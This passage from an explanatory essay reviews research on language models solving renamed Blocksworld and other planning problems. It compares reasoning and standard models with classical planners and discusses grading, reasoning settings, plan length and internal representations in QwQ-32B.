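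o4-mini did worse with the solver than without it. Only 13% of its first drafts worked, and it needed more than three revisions per problem on average. The likely problem was the programming language, which is fairly obscure, since o4-mini could solve most of the renamed problems directly.

### Standard models with more help

DeepSeek V3 is the only standard model in the table. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two are more closely matched than GPT-4o and o1. V3 solved 10.3% of the Mystery problems and R1-0528 solved 79.7%. R1-0528 is an updated version of R1 and writes much more than V3 before answering, so the difference in scores combines the effects of training and the extra text.

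Prompting alone can also raise a standard model's score considerably. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote the problems in PDDL, put sixteen solved examples in the prompt and checked the plans with VAL. The model solved 49.8% of the ordinary problems and 22.3% of those with misleading names, so it retained 45% of its accuracy.

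No standard model had reached 5% in the Arizona State group's zero-shot and one-shot tests, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 22.3% with sixteen examples means that a standard model's score depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. The model may not have been reasoning from the rules, since sixteen examples gave it far more to imitate than one would.

Bohnet and colleagues then had the model criticise its own plans and try again, up to ten times. It had to check each action's preconditions against the current state and write out the state that followed. When the model judged each plan by a vote among five such checks, it solved 37.8% of the Mystery problems. It solved 37.3% when VAL judged the plans instead, so better error detection would not have helped. The model was limited by its ability to find a better plan once it knew that the first was wrong.

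Kambhampati had reported that models made their plans worse by checking them. The wording of the instructions may explain why Bohnet and colleagues found the opposite. On ordinary problems with up to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from about 56% to about 80% with their full checking prompt. It barely improved when they removed the domain rules and the instructions to verify every action. Reasoning models do much of this checking without being prompted to.

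### Why did GPT-5.4 score 33%?

*An End-to-end Planning Framework with Agentic LLMs and PDDL* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which language models write PDDL for a classical planner to solve. As a baseline, it also tests the same models without the system, giving each three runs on 50 Mystery problems. In the paper's current version, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% without the system, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33.3%, lower than o1-preview's score in 2024.

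Chance can't explain a gap of 64 points. A score of 33% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7.

Renaming alone doesn't explain GPT-5.4's score of 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld either. The model also did badly on PlanBench problems with ordinary names, solving 49.3% in Logistics and 21.3% in Depots, where trucks carry crates that hoists then stack. La Malfa and colleagues don't give its score on the matching Blocksworld problems, so their results don't measure how much the new names lowered its accuracy.

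Their grading method could have widened the gap. They had another language model, GPT-5-mini, compare each answer with a reference plan and mark it wrong if the two didn't match, rather than checking it with a validator. A judge following these instructions could reject a valid plan that differs from the reference, such as GPT-4's six-step answer to the sample problem. A model that takes the safe approach of first putting every block on the table would lose many points this way.

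The same judge graded both models, so wrongly rejected plans could explain the gap only if GPT-5.4 wrote valid but unusual plans far more often than Gemini 3 Flash. La Malfa and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it grade the same answers three times. GPT-5.4's Mystery score moved by 6 points between gradings, which is worrying but only a tenth of the gap. The test also couldn't detect a steady bias, because a judge that rejects the same valid plan three times looks consistent. Running the saved answers through VAL would settle whether grading errors explain the gap.

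The other possible explanation is the reasoning setting. Users can choose how much GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers, or turn reasoning off. La Malfa and colleagues don't say which setting they used. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote in a footnote on Claude 3.7 that high reasoning greatly improves a model's performance and that they did not use it in their experiments.

GPT-5-mini's own results also point to the setting. This older and smaller model averaged 76.6% over the four PlanBench tasks in the study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 74.7%. (The paper doesn't give separate Mystery scores for these two.) Even if GPT-5.4 had solved every problem in the fourth task, a renamed version of Logistics, its average would have been

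(21.3 + 49.3 + 33.3 + 100) ÷ 4 = 51.0%.

GPT-5.4 most likely ran with little or no reasoning. This is an inference from its scores, which are much lower than GPT-5-mini's and would be odd if both models had reasoned at length.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

A study of mazes shows how much the setting can matter. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest route from the player to a treasure. A maze counted as solved only if the answer correctly stated whether a route existed, its length and the exact moves. The models could not use tools. The table shows how many of 100 mazes two OpenAI models solved at three settings.

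| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 used about 100 tokens per maze with reasoning off and about 1,000 on the low setting. GPT-5.4's increase was larger, from about 90 to about 1,450. The models used most of the extra tokens to turn the picture into a grid of characters and then try routes step by step.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 still solved all eight of the simplest mazes, which have almost no walls, but only four of the other 92. Evidently it could read the pictures but couldn't work out a route in most of the others.

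This comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the setting, unlike the one between GPT-4o and o1. A model with reasoning training lost most of its ability when it had to answer at once. GPT-4 with the step-by-step prompt wrote out its steps but lacked this training, and it solved only 9% of the Mystery problems. Together these results suggest that the gains since o1 depend both on the training and on being able to reason in writing before answering.

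That conclusion is tentative because mazes have simple rules and no unfamiliar names. We can't infer from the results what GPT-5.4 would score on Mystery Blocksworld at each setting, or whether reasoning helps more with unfamiliar names than with ordinary ones.

The maze results make the suspicion about GPT-5.4 more credible. Going from no reasoning to low reasoning raised its maze score by 73 points, more than the gap between it and Gemini 3 Flash on the Mystery problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 53 mazes, far more than GPT-5.4 without reasoning and far fewer than GPT-5.4 with it. Rodríguez Salgado notes that Gemini reasons in a hidden step that users can't switch off, so a researcher who uses the default settings might easily compare a Gemini model that reasons with a GPT model that doesn't.

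Nobody appears to have published a test of this, but anyone with access to GPT-5.4 could run it on the 600 ordinary and 600 Mystery problems at each setting and check the plans with VAL.

### What the original problems can still measure

The best models have little room left to improve on the standard problems. At 97% accuracy, a sample of 50 problems gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is too large to distinguish a model that solves 97% of all such problems from one that solves 99%. Using all 600 problems would reduce the error to about 0.7 points, but a model could score close to 100% on these small problems and still fail on larger ones.

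Nobody seems to have published Mystery scores for OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Fable or Google's Gemini 4. In mid-2026, the newest scores on Wizwand's *Planning on Mystery Blocksworld*, a page that collects results from papers, were those from Ishay and Lee. Researchers may have lost interest in running the strongest models on a test that cheaper ones nearly solve.

The problems are also public. A Stanford database now hosts the prompts and outputs from the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, along with their judgement of whether each plan was valid. In 2024, they guarded against contamination by generating new random names just before testing o1-preview. The later scores on the Mystery problems lack that check, so contamination could account for part of the rise from 53% to 97%.

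Remembering published answers probably doesn't explain most of R1's success. DeepSeek V3 and R1 share a base model, so both had the same chance to learn the problems during initial training on text, yet V3 solved only a tenth of them. DeepSeek could have added similar puzzles when it trained R1 to reason, but then R1 would have learned by practicing on them rather than by remembering published answers.

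The Stanford database lists PlanBench as not yet saturated, which is fair for weaker models. The Mystery problems still distinguish standard models from reasoning models, and they could show how one model's results change when it reasons more or less. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses them to evaluate a training method based on feedback from a solver. The problems remain useful for these purposes even though the top models score near the maximum, provided that the training data excludes the test problems.

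New problems are also easy to make. For their October 2026 study, Debnath and colleagues generated their own Mystery set with labels such as "pred7" and "act3", and did not tell the models that the names had been changed. These labels are short enough to copy reliably and don't suggest misleading meanings.

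## November 2025 to 2026: larger renamed problems and classical planners

By the end of 2025 the best models could solve most of PlanBench's renamed problems, but those have at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test, with 360 new problems from eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many of them as the best of three classical planners, under both ordinary and random names.

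### The problems and the planners

The eight domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition, the modern version of the contest for which McDermott disguised his delivery problem. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 problems in each domain, using the competition's range of sizes. The Blocksworld problems have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan one of the planners found has 1,194 steps. Since the problems were new, no model could have memorised their solutions.

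Each prompt contained the domain and the problem in PDDL, a solved problem from each of two other domains (Logistics and Gripper), and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per problem and could not use tools, so they could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan, and a valid plan of any length counted.

In the renamed version, random strings replace the names of all actions, relations and objects. Both versions are in PDDL, so the comparison avoids the change of prose style that complicates the early PlanBench results.

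The planners were LAMA, a common baseline in studies of language models, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

The first version of the study, from November 2025, tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, used LAMA as its only planner, and found GPT-5 about level with it. The 2026 version adds two newer Gemini models, two older GPT models and the competition-winning planners. GPT-5 is still about level with LAMA, having solved 205 problems to LAMA's 204, but it is well behind the competition winners. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners under ordinary names.

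### The scores

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 100% |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 100% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 100% |

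All the reasoning models kept more than half of their accuracy when the names were changed, but the better planners didn't always keep more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of problems under ordinary names, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 88% of its score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 59%. GPT-5 was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro under ordinary names but only slightly better under random ones. Something other than general planning ability must affect how much accuracy a model keeps, perhaps how it handles long random strings or what its developers trained it on.

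GPT-4.1 solved some problems with ordinary names and none with random ones, a pattern similar to GPT-4's in 2023. Because it solved so few ordinary problems, its zero is less informative than GPT-4's near-zero. Still, if GPT-4.1 had kept 74% of its accuracy after renaming, as GPT-5 did, it would have solved about 15 renamed problems. A score of zero is hard to reconcile with keeping more than about 15% of its accuracy.

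Corrêa and colleagues compare GPT models to measure progress over time. GPT-3.5 solved no problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary ones, and GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary and 152 renamed ones. The rise is real, but nearly all of it came in the four months between the tested versions of GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-4.1 is a standard model and GPT-5 is a reasoning model, a kind OpenAI had been selling since o1-preview. The jump therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two kinds of model, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1-preview did.

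The Gemini results are a better guide to recent progress because all three models reason before answering. Their scores rose from 161 to 233 to 245 under ordinary names and from 142 to 203 to 231 under random ones. The last step, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, added 12 problems under ordinary names and 28 under random ones. In 2023 and 2024, newer standard models had improved on ordinary problems but hardly at all on renamed ones.

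### Results by domain

| Domain | Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 | 29 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 | 31 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 | 45 |
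| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 | 34 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places on a grid | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 | 22 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 | 33 |

Each pair gives the number of problems solved out of 45, first with ordinary names and then with random ones. The planners' scores are the same with both.

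After renaming, DeepSeek-R1 kept 89% of its accuracy in Spanner and 16% in Blocksworld. The Blocksworld result alone would make R1 look almost as dependent on familiar names as the standard models of 2024, even though renaming had little effect on it in Spanner. A result from Mystery Blocksworld alone is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model depends on names in general.

Some scores went up after renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained four problems in Transport, Gemini 3 Pro gained four in Blocksworld and two in Rovers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained three in Transport and ten in Spanner. Random names can't make a problem easier to understand, so these gains probably reflect variation between runs, since each model tried each problem only once.

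This variation also makes it uncertain how much Gemini 3.1 Pro really lost. Both versions contain the same problems, so the chance error depends on how many problems switched between solved and unsolved. The domain totals imply at least 18 losses and 4 gains. With exactly those counts, the net loss of 14 would be about three standard errors, but with 32 losses and 18 gains it would be only about two. GPT-5's loss is not in the same doubt, because it lost 53 problems and did worse in every domain. A few repeated runs under each set of names would show how much of Gemini's loss is noise.

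### When the model recognises the domain

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the renamed problems to see whether it had identified each domain. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. In Sokoban, for example, it inferred that the rules describe pushing boxes around a grid, although the renaming had removed every word for a box, a grid or pushing. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

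Recognising a domain could help a model a great deal. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known method of first putting every block on the table, which it would otherwise have had to work out from the rules.

If the model depended on this kind of recall, it should have done much worse in the domains it failed to identify. It solved only 4 fewer problems in Childsnack and 1 fewer in each of Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. The table compares the two groups of domains and adds the same figures for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

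| Model | Domains Gemini 3.1 Pro identified | Domains it did not identify |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 (93%) | 141 → 134 (95%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 (59%) | 132 → 109 (83%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 (24%) | 107 → 81 (76%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 95% of its accuracy in the four domains it never identified. This is strong evidence that it doesn't solve renamed problems by translating them back into a famous puzzle and recalling how that puzzle works.

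But the two weaker models lost far more in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport than in the other four domains, so renaming seems to do more damage there. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about the same share in both groups. It may have avoided a larger loss in the first group because it recognised those four domains, or because it is better at tracking positions and stacks under strange names. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so recall may have contributed to the 97 problems it solved in those domains, though it can't account for the other 134.

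The evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to recognise Miconic is also weaker than it sounds. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's public interface returns only a high-level summary of Gemini's reasoning. The model could have recognised the domain in a passage that the summary left out. A model can also use a familiar method without naming its source.

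All eight domains were public before the study, and planning researchers have written about them for years. The model may have learned in training how to plan deliveries in general, for example, and could then apply this to lift passengers without identifying the problem as Miconic. The Logistics example in the prompt may also have helped, since it shows a complete delivery plan. Ruling out such transfer would require domains with new rules as well as new names.

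### Did Gemini beat the planners?

Under ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu comes entirely from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156, so the planner could easily have won with a different selection of domains. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as serving one sandwich after another.

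Taking the best of the three planners in each domain gives a total of 253 solved problems. This comparison is slightly unfair because each planner is chosen after the results are known, but it shows that classical planning can solve more problems with these resources than any one of the planners did alone.

The comparison is also between domain-independent planners and a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that can use knowledge of a particular domain. A short program built around the table method would easily solve all 45 Blocksworld problems. McDermott's kind of disguise doesn't stop a solver from using such knowledge if it can recognise the domain from its structure.

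A classical planner's failures are easier to deal with than a language model's. When a planner runs out of time or memory, it returns no plan, whereas a language model can return a plan that looks complete but is wrong.

Gemini's score is still striking for a language model. Three years after GPT-4 failed almost every renamed problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on problems with random names as a competition-winning planner, which could not solve all of them within half an hour.

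### Apple's larger stacks

Varying the problem size is a second way to test generalisation. A solver that understands the rules of Blocksworld should apply them as well to 50 blocks as to 5, except that a longer plan gives more chances for mistakes. o1-preview had nearly perfect scores on problems with 5 blocks but failed most problems with 6 to 20.

In June 2025 Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that this weakness was general (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle in steadily larger versions. The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on. One puzzle was Blocks World, with ordinary instructions about moving blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

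Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to about zero, at around 30 blocks in Blocks World. Standard versions of the same models did as well as the reasoning versions on the smallest puzzles, and sometimes better. They did worse on medium puzzles, and both versions failed on the largest. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less close to the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their token limit.

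Apple's Blocks World differs from PlanBench's in an important way. There are only three places where a stack can stand, and the finished tower has to be in the first. In the four-block version, the first stack has B on A, the second has D on C, and the third is empty. The goal is a tower with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. Ordinary Blocksworld doesn't care where on the table a tower stands, so four moves would be enough: D to the table, B onto D, C onto B and A onto C. Apple's version takes seven:

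1. B onto D
2. A to the third place
3. B onto A
4. D to the first place
5. B onto D
6. C onto B
7. A onto C

The first three moves empty the first place and leave A and B in a useful order. A model can't just spread all the blocks over the table, because the table has room for only three.

A similar method solves every even-sized version of the puzzle the models failed on. With N blocks, the solver moves all but the lowest block of the first stack onto the second, moves that lowest block to the third place, and puts the others back on top of it. It then builds the tower by taking blocks alternately from the second and third stacks. This takes 2N − 1 moves, so 30 blocks need at most 59.

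DeepSeek-R1 solved the four-block version in about 44% of attempts, though it solved 99% of PlanBench's ordinary problems, which have three to five blocks. Since the number of blocks is about the same, the extra difficulty must come from the restricted space, the required position or the prompt. The drop in R1's score is roughly as large as the one caused by changing the names on PlanBench.

Apple used only one puzzle for each number of blocks, with the same starting and final arrangement every time. The 25 attempts therefore measure how often a model solves that puzzle, not how well it does on 30-block problems in general. When Shojaee and colleagues set R1's temperature to 0, its accuracy dropped to zero at four blocks, but this may be little more than one wrong answer repeated.

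### The reply to Apple

Sceptics welcomed the Apple study. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus said that it supported his long-standing argument that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. But he acknowledged one weakness, that many people also fail at the larger puzzles. He quoted Kambhampati's more moderate view that reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. On that view, a model that collapses at 30 blocks could handle more with better training.

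*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written with extensive help from Anthropic's Claude Opus, is the best-known reply. It points out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that models deliberately cut short their long answers to Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Apple has since removed the impossible puzzles and answered that models made mistakes in Tower of Hanoi long before they ran out of space. Neither objection applies to Blocks World, where every puzzle has a solution and the answers are short.

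Lawsen objects to the instructions for Blocks World. Apple's prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", but its checker accepted any valid plan. Finding some plan for a Blocksworld problem is easy, and a program can find a nearly shortest one in time proportional to the number of blocks. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. A model that followed the instruction may have spent its effort searching for the shortest plan when any valid plan would have passed.

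This is a fair criticism, and the revised Apple paper prints a prompt without the word "minimum". Its answers to critics don't mention the change, so it is unclear which wording produced the published scores. But the objection probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. Lawsen ran no Blocks World experiment, and a model that fails to find the shortest plan can still submit a longer one. Running the same puzzles with both instructions would be an easy test.

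Later results show that reasoning models in general are not limited to 30 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 competition problems in Blocksworld, and GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic. These results are evidence against any claim that reasoning in text must fail after a few dozen steps. They don't directly contradict Apple's results, because the competition problems have an unlimited table and Apple never tested these models.

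### How long are the plans?

The competition study accepted any valid plan, however long. In April 2026 Bohnet and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest one. They gave it the rules in PDDL, one solved example and Blocksworld problems of increasing size. The facts about the starting state were in scrambled order, so the model had to work out which blocks belonged to the same tower.

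They designed most of the problems so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Let T be the set of blocks that the goal mentions, each starting in a different tower, and let depth(b) be the number of blocks on top of b. The shortest plan has

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

steps, where the sum covers every block b in T. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first. In their smallest problem with several goals combined, b3 has to go on b16. There are seven blocks on b3 and three on b16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps. Gemini 3 Pro found one of that length.

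The group also rewrote the problems, keeping the same underlying rules, as puzzles about a graph, which is a set of points (called nodes) connected by arrows.

| Blocksworld | Graph problem |
|---|---|
| the table | a root node |
| the hand | a transfer node that can hold one other node |
| x is on y | an arrow from y to x |
| nothing is on x | no arrow leaves x |
| unstack x from y | detach x from y |
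| stack x on y | attach x to y |
| put down x | attach x to the root |
| pick up x | detach x from the root |

This goes further than Mystery Blocksworld in one respect, because it reverses the direction of the relations and describes the problem in a different form. It is gentler in another, because "root", "attach" and "detach" are meaningful words that fit the new description, with no false hints or random strings to copy. It comes close to the control missing in 2024, a disguised Blocksworld in natural English.

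| Problems | What grows | Number | Solved as blocks | Solved as a graph | Solved by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | tower height | 48 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Harvest | towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | height, towers and goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| Interleaved Harvest | towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | – | 10 |

Across the first three sets, Gemini 3 Pro solved 43 of 124 problems as blocks and 41 as graphs, keeping 95% of its accuracy. It kept 87% in the competition study, where the new names were random strings. The problems and prompts differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results are consistent with the random strings themselves causing part of the loss in that study.

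In the Grand Challenge, the model solved eight problems in both forms, eight only as blocks and six only as graphs. Some of those six were among the largest in the set. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the graph form may lead the model to reason more deeply on hard problems. A simpler explanation is chance, since a model near the limit of its ability may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Bohnet and colleagues don't report repeated attempts that would distinguish between these explanations.

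When Gemini 3 Pro solved a High Towers or Grand Challenge problem stated in terms of blocks, its plan was always as short as possible. The longest of these plans has 619 steps and solves a problem with 12 towers of about 310 blocks each. The shortest plan is easy to choose in these problems because each goal block is in its own tower. The solver only has to remove whatever is on top of the goal blocks and then stack the goal blocks in order, without weighing alternatives. The hard part is keeping track of thousands of blocks without a mistake.

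Interleaved Harvest requires more thought because two goal blocks share each tower, and the shortest plan moves some of them straight to the finished tower without putting them on the table first. Only 5 of Gemini 3 Pro's 18 valid plans were as short as possible, and most of the others were about 25% to 35% too long. With 12 towers, Gemini's plan had 182 steps and LAMA's had 260, while the shortest has 152. On the problems with 8 and 10 towers, LAMA found the shortest plan and Gemini didn't. Gemini seems to have defaulted to clearing everything to the table, which is safe but wastes moves.

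The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, but its detailed counts come to 33% and 36%. The comparison with LAMA also needs care because the point where LAMA "hits a wall" depends partly on its time limit, which was 60 seconds per problem here and 30 minutes in the competition study. Another planner, which searches for provably shortest plans, solved at most one problem with the 60-second limit.

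Bohnet and colleagues say the earlier version of the competition study shows that models can solve Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of 1,194 steps. But 477 is the number of blocks in the largest problem in that set, and 1,194 steps is the length of the longest plan that LAMA found. Corrêa and colleagues say only that the models produced valid plans of several hundred steps, and that GPT-5 produced a much longer one in Miconic.

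### What the plans cost

Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and this rate stayed roughly constant as the plans grew. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works through the problem one step at a time in its written reasoning. The summaries of that reasoning support this interpretation. In the 22-step example, the model lists the seven blocks above b3 and the three above b16, then writes out the actions that remove them.

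The constant rate differs from what Apple saw in 2025, when models wrote less as they approached their limit. Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts were often among its longest. But on the largest problems, it sometimes produced only a fragment, such as a 16-step answer to a problem that needs 1,614.

A token limit doesn't explain the failures very well. In the Grand Challenge, most failures on ordinary blocks began at plans of about 500 steps, which would take about 23,500 tokens at 47 tokens per step. Gemini 3 Pro should have had plenty left if its limit was similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the competition study, which was 65,536. It may have needed many more tokens on the problems it failed, or stopped tracking the state correctly before reaching any limit.

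Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for longer on renamed problems and sometimes reached its token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the 14 problems it lost. It kept 94% of its accuracy but needed much longer reasoning to do so, which means it still depends on familiar names, though less than a model that fails on the renamed problems.

The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved fewer problems than any of the planners and needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, more than 120 times as much. Google and OpenAI don't publish these figures for their models, but Corrêa and colleagues estimate that energy use differs by several orders of magnitude. A classical planner is the obvious first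 choice for a problem already written in PDDL.

A language model could also write a planner once instead of producing every plan itself. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, recommend this approach because people can verify the program and then run it on many problems with little computation. Lawsen similarly asked models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. The models mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. Ishay and Lee's results with a solver suggest that renaming need not prevent this approach from working.

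## February 2026: what happens inside a reasoning model

The experiments described so far compare a model's answers under different names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Dmitrii Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the numbers a model computes while it works on a renamed problem. They found that the model's internal representation of a word like "attack" gradually comes to reflect the word's role in the puzzle, and resembles its representations of other words used in the same role. They also found some evidence that this change helps the model solve the problem, although the effect was small.

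This kind of work requires access to a model's parameters, which OpenAI and Google keep private, so the group used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. It has 32.5 billion parameters, according to Qwen's model page, *QwQ-32B*. Qwen made it from a standard model, Qwen2.5-32B, by training it first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy under different names

The group wrote each of 300 four-block problems with 15 different sets of names: PlanBench's Mystery names and 14 new sets. Each prompt included a solved example. The table compares several models on the ordinary problems and on the versions with PlanBench's names.

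| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 3,633 | 16,186 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 48% | 19% | 1,162 | 9,200 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 92% | 18% | 556 | 3,837 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% | 10% | 2,674 | 10,636 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% | 2,387 | 8,500 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21% | 0% | 71 | 1,390 |

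QwQ-32B kept 36% of its accuracy and wrote more than four times as much. The two "distilled" models, which are standard models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning, also wrote at length. They did worse on the renamed problems than GPT-4.1, a standard model with a step-by-step prompt, so writing a lot before answering is evidently not enough to do well on them.

QwQ-32B's accuracy also depended heavily on which new names the problems used. The group later added five more sets of names to test its explanation of the differences. This table shows about half of the 20 sets.

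| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved | Set |
|---|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% | original |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% | original |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% | original |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% | original |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% | added |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% | added |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% | original |
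| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% | added |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% | original |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% | added |

Accuracy with PlanBench's names is 33% here and 35% in the comparison of models. Excluding the random strings, which are a special case, accuracy on the original sets of names ranges from 5% to 48% and averages 25%. Someone who tested QwQ-32B with only the gardening words would have concluded that it could hardly solve renamed problems, while someone who used only the set with "whisper" and "banish" would have put its accuracy at nearly half.

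Kharlapenko and colleagues think that names are hardest for the model when they share a theme. Planting, harvesting and pruning are parts of a familiar activity with its own order of events, which the model has to set aside. Names with no common theme are easier to treat as labels. The legal terms fit this explanation, as do "open" and "close".

The added cooking words don't fit the idea that coherent names make the problems harder. Their relations are also about cooking ("plated", "fresh", "marinated"), so the set is one of the most coherent, yet QwQ-32B did slightly better with it than with the average set. The gardening set, by contrast, uses gardening words only for its actions, and its relations include "crystal", "vortex" and "cipher". Coherence may matter, but the worst sets could involve a more specific kind of interference, such as a name that suggests the wrong effect, like "release"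 for picking up. The twenty sets differ in too many ways at once to settle the question, and experiments that change only some of the names are better suited to it.

Accuracy still fell from 96% to 29% with invented words, which give no false hints. Most of the drop with a typical set of replacement words therefore seems to come from losing the familiar words. Badly chosen replacements can then remove most of the remaining accuracy.

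The settings may have made all these scores too low. The group always took the model's most probable next token and stopped each attempt at 24,576 tokens. Qwen advises against always taking the most probable token because QwQ-32B can then repeat itself endlessly. Attempts at renamed problems averaged 16,000 tokens, so some probably reached the limit, either because the model repeated itself or because it needed more space. This would lower the scores on renamed problems more than on ordinary ones, and so exaggerate the effect of the names.

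### The random strings

With random strings as names, QwQ-32B solved 65% of the problems using about 2,000 tokens each, while other renamed problems typically took 15,000 to 20,000. The group read the model's reasoning and found that it had identified the task as Blocksworld and matched each string to an ordinary action. They did not see it do this with other names.

They concluded that some version of Mystery Blocksworld had been in QwQ-32B's training data. This is plausible, since PlanBench's version with random names had been public since 2023. But this test used different strings, so the model can't have recalled a stored answer written in them. If contamination is the explanation, the model had learned more generally that a planning problem full of gibberish is likely to be Blocksworld with the names changed.

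Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. PlanBench's Mystery prompt calls the objects "object a" and "object b", but the renamed prompt that Kharlapenko and colleagues print calls them "Block A" and "Block B". In a problem such as "Block C ivbmyg Block A", the word "block" is the only real clue to the subject, and a model that knows Blocksworld could guess the rest without having seen a disguised version. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld under random names even when the objects had random names too.

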